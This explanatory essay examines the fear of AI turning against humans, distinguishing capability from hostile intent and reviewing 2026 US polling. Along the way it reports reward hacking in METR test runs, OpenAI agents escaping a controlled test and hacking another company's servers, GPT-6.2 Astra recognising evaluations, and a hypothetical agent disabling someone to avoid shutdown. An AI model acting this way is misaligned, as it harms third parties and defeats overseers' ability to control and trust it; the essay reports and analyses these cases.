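# The fear that AI will turn against humans, and the difference between capability and hostile intent

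## What does it mean for an AI to turn against humans?

People who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will turn against humans usually argue that a machine that can learn will keep learning, eventually become smarter than the people who made it, and then turn on them. Writers on the subject call this outcome an AI takeover, in which AI systems come to override human decisions by force, through control of money and infrastructure, or gradually, as people hand over more and more of the work.

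Some AI safety researchers share this worry. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, November 2026) collects their recent warnings. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The magazine called his timeline an outlier. Most people in this small field expect the extreme risks to be a few years off, and many of their premises remain strongly disputed.

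The lay version of the fear contains four claims: the machine learns, it surpasses us, it develops its own goals, and those goals are hostile. Each claim can be true while the next is false, although together they sound like stages of a single process, each leading to the next.

A spam filter learns. It adjusts to the messages that people mark as junk, and it will never outthink anybody. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins also learned from data, and it surpasses every biologist at that one job, yet there is no outcome in the world that it acts to bring about: it takes in a chemical sequence and returns a shape. For a goal without hostility, imagine a robot vacuum cleaner whose makers trained it by rewarding every gram of dust it sucked up. It might come to tip out its own bin and clean up the same dust again. Its makers never wanted that, so in one plain sense the goal is the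 machine's own, and still nobody would call the machine hostile. (Some people mean more than this by "goals of its own", namely goals that the machine freely chose, and that leads into the disputes about free will.)

Capability is what a system can do, whatever it aims at, and is measured by the tasks it completes. A goal is an outcome that the system's behaviour works toward across different circumstances. Hostile intent means aiming to harm people as an end in itself, rather than harming them in pursuit of another goal.

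Expert warnings can be hard to interpret without these distinctions. For example, Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. She expects that if AI systems go through a feedback loop of improving AI, the resulting systems could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". This is a claim about capability, while whether there would be a conflict depends on what the systems pursue and who directs them. A high test score doesn't establish either. Separately, people disagree about whether intelligence brings particular goals with it. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Capability still matters a great deal to the fear because it determines how much damage a system with bad goals could do.

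### How current systems learn

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a very large collection of numbers and a fixed procedure for turning text into a prediction of what comes next. Training means using data or feedback to adjust those numbers until the model's outputs score better.

A language model is first trained to predict text. The training program feeds it a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.1 if *p* was 0.9 and about 4.6 if *p* was 0.01. The program slightly adjusts each number in the model to lower the penalty, then moves on to more text. After training on an enormous amount of text, the model can continue almost any kind of writing, including threats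 and revenge stories, so a hostile sentence from it is weak evidence of a hostile goal.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers or carries out whole tasks, and a human rater, another model or an automatic checker scores them. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The score is usually called a "reward", but it is a quantity in a calculation, and the procedure works the same whether or not the model feels anything. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the solution, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

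The resulting goals come from training; developers don't write them in by hand. Training favours whatever scores well, which may differ from what the developers had in mind, as with the vacuum cleaner. Researchers use the term misalignment for a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users want. Small cases are common enough that METR checks its test runs for "reward hacks", in which a model gets the score without doing the task as intended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, software and staff both flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to re-score them.

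A released AI model does not normally keep learning, contrary to the popular picture. Answering a question uses the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, without changing them. Changing them takes a separate training run, with its own data and a lot of computing power. Developers also have a reason to keep a released model fixed, because they test a particular version before release, and a model that changed afterwards would no longer be the one they had tested.

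One qualification is that an AI agent, a system that takes actions through software tools over many steps, can keep notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test made of small turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-6 Astra chose which notes to carry forward and devised a shorthand for recording where objects were and which moves to make next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about three times as high, with no change to the model itself, once the software around it retained its reasoning and condensed long histories.

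The other qualification is that developers retrain their models and release new versions, and they increasingly use existing models to help. METR staff worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Staff told METR that the AI served mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which rates the newer model GPT-6.2 Astra as the first the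 company has released to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. AI is therefore helping to improve AI, but for now people still decide what to train, test and release.

### How far capability had gone by autumn 2026

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, which leaves little room to measure further progress on that test. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra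 scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the plain set of supporting software that ARC Prize uses to compare models on equal terms. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol under the same conditions, and says Astra's widely repeated 99.9% came from a different harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. All these tests are tidier than ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and ARC Prize says its games lack the open-endedness of the real world. The time horizon is also an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

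Newer evidence from November shows the same unevenness. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from internal data from OpenAI and Google that forecasts built on benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do on real research, and that the gap is widening. He has a point about the current level of ability, but that level is still rising steeply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents'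 success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Machines thus surpass us at a growing number of tasks, but not at many others, especially those that rely heavily on judgement.

### What it means to say that a program wants something

None of these figures measures what a system aims at. But people regularly describe programs as having aims, often with good reason. Someone playing chess against a computer thinks "it wants my queen", moves the queen, and plays better as a result. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and would act sensibly on them. In principle the player could predict the next move from the physics of the chips or from the program's code, but neither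 method is practical in a timed game.

A traditional chess program searches through sequences of moves, scores each resulting position (a queen counts for roughly nine pawns), and picks the move that leads to the best score its opponent cannot prevent. A player who thinks "it wants my queen" can predict the program's choice fairly well without knowing whether anything inside it resembles human wanting. Dennett thought that if such predictions work reliably enough, there is no deeper fact to discover about whether a system has beliefs and desires. Other philosophers disagree and want to know what is going on inside the system before attributing beliefs or desires to it.

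A chess program will ignore the queen if it can give checkmate, so "it wants to win" describes it better than "it wants the queen". A player who also expected the program to gloat, or to bear a grudge after losing, would be relying on experience with human opponents, since nothing the program had done would suggest either. Similarly, if a larger system keeps finding new ways around obstacles to the same outcome, it is reasonable to credit it with a goal in the sense defined above, but crediting it with resentment or a wish to dominate would require separate evidence.

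### Malice, indifference, misuse and accident

An AI system could come to harm people in any of four ways, and everyday life has examples of each.

A neighbour who lets down a man's tyres because he hates him is acting out of malice. A driver who is late for work and splashes the people at a bus stop is indifferent. He has nothing against them, and the harm is a by-product of his getting to work. If a fraudster uses an AI program to copy a young woman's voice and rings her grandmother for money, that is misuse, and all the ill will is the fraudster's. If a navigation app with an out-of-date map sends a lorry towards a bridge too low for it, that is an accident, because nobody intended or foresaw the damage.

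Only malice fully fits the phrase "turn against us." The routes to harm can combine, as when a criminal uses an agent that does more damage than he asked for, but they call for different precautions. Restricting who may use a system helps against fraudsters but doesn't prevent errors caused by a faulty map. Indifference is the hardest to classify because it can look just like malice to the people it harms. A capable system with some other goal might repeatedly obstruct people, and adapt when they resisted, even though harming them was no part of its goal.

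The two differ in whether they aim at the harm or merely foresee it. A dentist who drills a tooth knows that it will hurt, but she does not aim at the pain. We can tell because she would gladly drill without causing any if she could. Similarly, the driver would be just as content if the people at the bus stop had stepped back in time. But the neighbour's plan would have failed if the tyres had stayed up.

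Some harms are harder to classify because they are means to an end. A burglar who locks up a caretaker does so deliberately, but only because the burglary depends on it. An AI agent that disabled the person about to switch it off, so that it could finish its task, would be acting in the same way. It would harm that person deliberately, but without hostile intent as defined here.

Researchers can test whether harm is a machine's goal without first settling what goes on inside it. They can run the task again with a harmless way to reach the same outcome, and see whether the harm persists. If it disappears, it was probably a means or a by-product. If the system goes out of its way to hurt people when it gains nothing else by doing so, hostile intent becomes the better description. The same question applies to the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into another company's servers during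 a test. The method's weakness is that it assumes a system behaves in a rerun as it would anywhere else. According to passages Zvi quotes, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated.

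## How many people fear it, and what do they think would do the harm?

Most Americans tell pollsters that they worry about AI as a threat to humanity, but the share varies with the question and can fall below half. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from late September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Ten days earlier, 63% told Politico's pollster that the risk of advanced AI destroying humanity was at least moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In October, only 33% told ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that there is a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

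The worry predates this autumn's headlines. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) found that 69% of respondents were concerned about "AI dominating humans" in the summer of 2025. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, from March 2026, asked about technology in general and found that 41% were concerned that some technology will end the human race. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) asked about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about the speed of AI development and about human control, and the Los Angeles Times reported the results in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

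| Poll | Date | Sample | Question (exact wording in quotation marks) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | "How concerned are you about the following issues surrounding AI?" Item: "AI dominating humans" | 69% at least somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | March 2026 | US adults | Concern that a technology will cause the end of the human race on Earth | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
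| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| CBS News | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 US adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
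| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | October 2026 | US adults on an Ipsos panel | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | October 2026 | US adults | Speed of AI development; importance of the government keeping AI under human control | 64% "too fast"; about 8 in 10 "extremely" or "very" important |

### Why the shares differ so much

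People can be concerned about something they think is improbable. Most people who fit a smoke alarm don't expect a fire, but a fire would be bad enough to make even a small chance worth worrying about. Human extinction is about as bad as an outcome can get, so someone who puts the chance at one in fifty can reasonably answer "somewhat concerned", but would hardly call the risk high or extinction likely. Words such as "could" and "potentially" make it even easier to agree, since a respondent can accept that AI might threaten our survival and also believe that people would deal with the threat in time.

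The headline figures also combine several answers. Quinnipiac's 73% is made up of 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. Politico's 63% includes 17% who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. In Verasight's poll, the largest group among the concerned, 28%, chose the mildest option, "somewhat".

Most of the disagreement between the polls disappears once the mild answers are set aside. The headline figures in the four polls span 40 points, but the figures for strong answers span only 8. They are 41% in Verasight's poll (very or extremely concerned), 38% in Quinnipiac's, 37% in Politico's and 33% in ABC's. The agreement is partly luck, because "very concerned" and "high risk" don't mean the same thing. Still, a reasonable reading is that somewhat more than a third of American adults hold the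 fear strongly, and roughly another three in ten hold a milder version.

The answer options also affect the results. Quinnipiac offered two degrees of concern and two of unconcern, while Verasight offered three and one. Verasight respondents who weren't much bothered had to choose between "somewhat concerned" and "not at all concerned", and the 69% includes everyone who chose the first. Broader questions about AI show a similar effect. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI is bad for society and 42% said it is good, which leaves almost nobody undecided. Reuters and Ipsos asked in September about AI's impact on society and found 39% negative and 11% positive, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The other half were not sure or did not answer.

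YouGov's 41% is harder to explain, because it also counts people who are "somewhat concerned". YouGov's question named an outcome, the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac's named only a threat. YouGov also asked about technology in general, six months before the September polls. Polls that use the word "likely" also produce different figures. *AI can do a lot of things* (Android Central, 2025) reports that 53% of adults in October 2025 thought it at least somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity, while *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of registered voters called AI-caused extinction likely.

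### People using AI, or AI acting alone

Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion. CBS News likewise found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry that people will use the models to do so.

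The two results are compatible because the polls asked different questions. Quinnipiac made people choose, so its 33% is the share who fear the machine more than its users. It leaves out everyone who fears both but fears the users more. CBS News asked about each danger separately, and a majority worried about machines acting alone. Quinnipiac's poll therefore doesn't show that only a third of Americans fear AI acting alone.

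Quinnipiac's wording covers everyone from a lone fraudster to an army, but answers to other questions hint at which people respondents have in mind. In May, 78% of adults told CBS News (2026) that AI companies and developers are trying to give themselves more power, and 78% that the companies are trying to replace human workers. Smaller majorities said they are trying to bring about scientific and medical advances (71%) or make tasks easier (68%). In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Respondents may also have foreign governments in mind. CBS News' *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms* reports that a large portion of the public believed other countries could use AI models to harm people.

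These polls show that many people fear harm from AI acting alone, but they don't measure how many expect malice. Respondents who worry about "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity" may be thinking of malice, indifference or accident, and "AI dominating humans" is just as broad. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a "high risk" of AI hacking secure computer systems, but they may have been thinking of a criminal with an AI tool rather than an agent acting without orders.

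Some people do have the film version in mind. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota who took part in the AP-NORC coverage, brought up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and added that people relate to it. Yet his main concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Similarly, 8 in 10 adults want the government to keep AI under human control, but people can want this without believing that AI would want to harm them.

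Most Americans want stricter oversight of AI. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Fewer want to halt development. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing development, on the grounds that AI is already "good enough", and continuing it, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue.

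### How extinction ranks beside other worries

When a poll lists several possible harms, extinction tends to come near the bottom. The ABC poll gives the clearest comparison because it asked about the level of risk for each:

| Possible result of the growth of AI | Share who see a "high risk" |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
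| Increasing economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

YouGov's March survey on technology in general shows a similar gap. In it, 84% of respondents were concerned about misinformation, 83% about personal privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance, compared with the 41% concerned about the end of the human race.

Jobs come up in nearly every poll. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll with the same title as the September one, found 70% expecting fewer job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. But only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. The ABC poll found a milder version of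 this pattern, with a majority calling AI bad for society and half saying it is good for them personally.

Extinction ranks low among people's fears, but the share who see a high risk of it is still substantial. Only about twice as many people see a high risk of losing many jobs, although extinction would be vastly worse and nothing like it has ever happened. In the AP-NORC poll, adults were about as likely to want the government to keep AI under human control as to want it to protect the country's workforce. Both goals came well ahead of promoting innovation or competing with China.

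### Whether the fear has grown

Comparable long-run data on opinion about AI is rare, and most surveys give only a snapshot (Our World in Data, *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*). This makes trends harder to establish than single results.

In one of the longer survey series, Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% in the summer of 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, with 52% in June 2026. The share who were more excited fell from 18% to 9% over the whole period.

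Pew changed its question after the first survey. The 2021 version described "artificial intelligence computer programs" that learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. The new wording doesn't explain the rise, because the figure moved by a single point when the wording changed, and the 14-point jump came between two later surveys with identical wording. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, was reaching a mass public in the first half of 2023, between those two surveys. It is a plausible cause of the jump, though a poll series can't prove it.

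In Quinnipiac's shorter series, opinion shifted later. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and the share answering "more harm" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, then was 53% in September. By March, "more good" had fallen only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion had fallen from 18% to 11%. Much of the growth in "more harm" therefore probably came from people who previously had no opinion, rather than from former optimists.

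The two-point dip since March is too small to distinguish from sampling error. A poll's margin of error is the range within which its figure should fall 95 times out of 100 if chance in drawing the sample were the only source of error. For a simple random sample, the margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* is the number of people. With *p* at one half and 1,397 people, as in March, the margin is 2.6 percentage points. Quinnipiac reports 3.3 because it also allows for the precision lost through its sampling design and weighting. The September margin was 3.5. The margin for the difference between the two polls is √(3.3² + 3.5²), or about 4.8 points, so a real change of a few points in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

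Pew and Quinnipiac both asked about AI in daily life, which a person can dislike without expecting it to kill anyone. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* addresses the fear more directly. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern that AI will bring humanity to an end rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, moving from 45% to 44%. A national average would show a moderate rise and hide this difference.

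### What the incidents of summer 2026 changed

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, at first without either company knowing. The available figures show at most a small rise in fear afterwards.

In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August sample was about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 4 points. The share who answered "more harm than good" in Quinnipiac's polls did not rise between March and September. Pew's latest survey ended on 28 June, before the hack, so it can't show any effect of the hack.

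Polls on the speed of AI development don't show a surge either. In early May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought AI was advancing too fast, and in October AP-NORC found 64%. The pollsters used different wording, so the lower figure doesn't prove that people became less worried over the summer. But large majorities already thought AI was moving too fast before the incidents became public.

There is some evidence on the other side. YouGov titled its results from 18 to 21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). By the time of the September polls, however, a researcher at Anthropic had also publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about these calls. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders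 who warn of human extinction sincerely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make the products look more powerful. Any increase in September could therefore have come from the incidents, the warnings or both, and surveys taken after all of these events can't separate their effects. Most of the fear was there already, since Verasight measured its 69% a year before the hack.

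### Who fears it most

Women are more likely than men to be concerned about AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned. Including those who were somewhat concerned, the shares were 87% and 73%. Among men, 12% were not concerned at all, compared with 5% of women. But the question was about AI in general, so the results don't directly show whether women are also more afraid of a takeover.

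On several measures, younger people are more worried about AI than older people. In the ABC poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 or older. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Generation Z (here, adults born from 1997 to 2008) expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 57% of the oldest generation. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes improved for two years, then cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) also found views tilting negative even among younger adults.

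But when Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about AI, the generations barely differed. In each generation from Gen Z to the baby boomers, 78% to 82% were very or somewhat concerned, as were 72% of people born before 1946. Younger adults were, if anything, slightly calmer about the pace of AI. In YouGov's poll in late May and early June, 28% of adults under 45 thought AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older adults. Young adults stand out in what they expect AI to do to society and to their job prospects, which is unsurprising because most of their careers are ahead of them. None of this shows that they are more likely to expect extinction.

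People who use AI seem to view it somewhat less negatively than those who don't, but many still worry about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 34% of heavy users and 46% of non-users held negative views in early 2026. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48% of daily users are worried about AI. Using AI may soften people's views, but people who already dislike it may also avoid using it.

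People who say they know more about AI tend to be more concerned about it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Those who said they knew a great deal were also the most likely to be very excited, at 12% compared with 3%. In YouGov's March survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned about a technology ending the human race, about the same as the public as a whole.

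The largest recent change is in how opinion divides by party. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction. In YouGov's September figures, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Rutgers found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%, though the overall level had hardly changed.

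The partisan gap may exist partly because people follow their political leaders. President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax and supports rapid development. The gap was nearly absent in 2023 and wide by 2026. Since the AI systems are the same for both parties, this suggests that the fear depends on more than what AI can do. Even so, in Politico's poll, 60% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, as did 70% of those who voted for Kamala Harris.

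All these polls sampled Americans, so their exact percentages can't be applied to countries with different politics and a different history with machines. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that opinion in Britain was moving in the same direction by September.

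## How firm and how well informed is the fear?

Most people who expect AI to wipe out humanity don't treat it as an urgent political issue. When The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% called human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. According to Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, exactly 25% of all voters expected extinction and still left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among all other voters, 5% or 6% put AI in their top two, and rounding could explain the difference.

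Other polls from 2026 also put AI low on the list of issues. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked people in June to name the most important political issue in their own words. About a third said the economy, and AI does not appear in the published list of answers, which goes down to climate at 1%. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues early in the year, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous twelve months.

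By the midterm elections in November, AI had become a campaign issue mainly through the data centres that run it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026), 48% of registered voters named the cost of living as the top issue for their vote. Separately, 42% said that limiting the construction of data centres was very important or the most important issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. But the network's earlier polling had traced local opposition to worries about the environment and resources, and opposing a data centre does not necessarily mean fearing an AI takeover.

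People can sincerely fear AI and still give it low priority. When a survey asks for their top two issues, they may choose more immediate concerns, such as paying the rent. Voters may also think that no candidate would do anything about AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that making AI a party-political matter reduces its potential to mobilise people.

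Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move fast. He compares it with abortion, where polls showed that overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had guaranteed a right to abortion, would be unpopular, but didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. There is a hint of the same pattern in his own poll, where voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. If he is right, many people hold the belief without having had much reason to think it through or compare it with their other beliefs.

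### Do people's answers fit together?

From 23 to 27 October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 adults how likely five predictions about AI were to come true at some point. In that poll, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity.

| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% |
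| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% |
| AI will help solve problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% |
| AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it | 25% | 38% | 63% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% |

The first and fourth predictions seem to conflict, yet majorities called each of them likely. At least 24% of respondents must have called both likely. Even if all of the 39% who thought it unlikely that AI will never surpass us were among the 63% who expected it to escape control, the rest of that 63% would have called both likely. In general, the share holding two beliefs *A* and *B* is at least *P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*) − 1, which here is 0.61 + 0.63 − 1 = 0.24. (Rounding in the published figures could lower this to 23%.) The true overlap could be as high as 61%, and would be about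 38% if the two answers were unrelated.

These people may not be contradicting themselves. Nobody has managed to control the influenza virus, which has no intelligence, and prisoners sometimes escape from guards who are as clever as they are. A machine of merely human intelligence that could copy itself and work all night might be very hard to control too. This reading is a little strained, because in the poll's wording humans lose control because AI is "so intellectually advanced". But some respondents may have taken "human intelligence" to include wisdom or creativity, which they think a machine will always lack.

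The word "somewhat" also explains part of the overlap. Someone with no idea whether it will rain tomorrow could reasonably call both rain and a dry day somewhat likely, although only one can happen. Most of the people who accepted either prediction chose "somewhat likely." Calling both "very likely" would be much harder to defend, but the figures don't show that anyone did, since the 22% and 25% who gave that answer could be different people.

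Another explanation is agreement bias, the tendency of some respondents to say yes to whatever statement a pollster puts to them. All five predictions, hopeful and dire, got between 53% and 64%, as one would expect if many people were agreeing out of habit. Suppose 24% of the sample answered "likely" to everything. The other 76% could then have been consistent, with 37% of the sample expecting AI never to surpass us and 39% expecting it to escape control. Within that group, 38% (29 of the 76 points) would have called the destruction of humanity likely, well below the published 53%.

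That calculation only illustrates how large the effect could be, because the published totals don't show how each person answered the whole list. The answer options may have added to the problem. The table has no column for "not sure", but 13% said they were not sure on the question just before it, which asked whether AI's effect on humanity would be positive or negative. People without a view on the five predictions may have picked one of the middle answers.

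I therefore put more weight on the 20% who called the destruction of humanity very likely than on the 53%. The 20% figure is close to the 17% who told Politico's pollster in September 2026 that destruction was "almost certain", and not far below The Argument's 27%.

### How far an hour's talk moves people

Beliefs that people have rarely examined should be easy to shift, and a small study at Harvard suggests that they are. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a book event on 11 March 2026. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will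 cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the study reports as a rise from 50% to 70%. The median exaggerates the shift because, when answers are given in ranges, it can only move a whole range at a time. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. In the second survey, 29 people chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

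Those who knew least about the subject changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the average rise was 12 points. The average rise was 10 points among those with moderate familiarity and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, too few to establish a trend. The groups had started with similar estimates. Newcomers also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour's exposure.

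Soares has a stake in the result. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk, and co-wrote both the study and the book the talk was based on (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). The audience had chosen to attend an event about that book, and its starting estimates were far above those of AI researchers. Respondents were also asked to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which probably raised their estimates. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems, including the social pressure to give a higher answer after such a talk. The study had no comparison group or later survey, so it can't show how much of the shift came from the arguments or how long it lasted. The difference between newcomers and the rest is still informative, because both groups attended the same event.

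### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Some critics say extinction warnings distract people from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* raised the same concern about stories of superintelligence. If this is right, people's other concerns about AI should weaken as their fear of a takeover grows.

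Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

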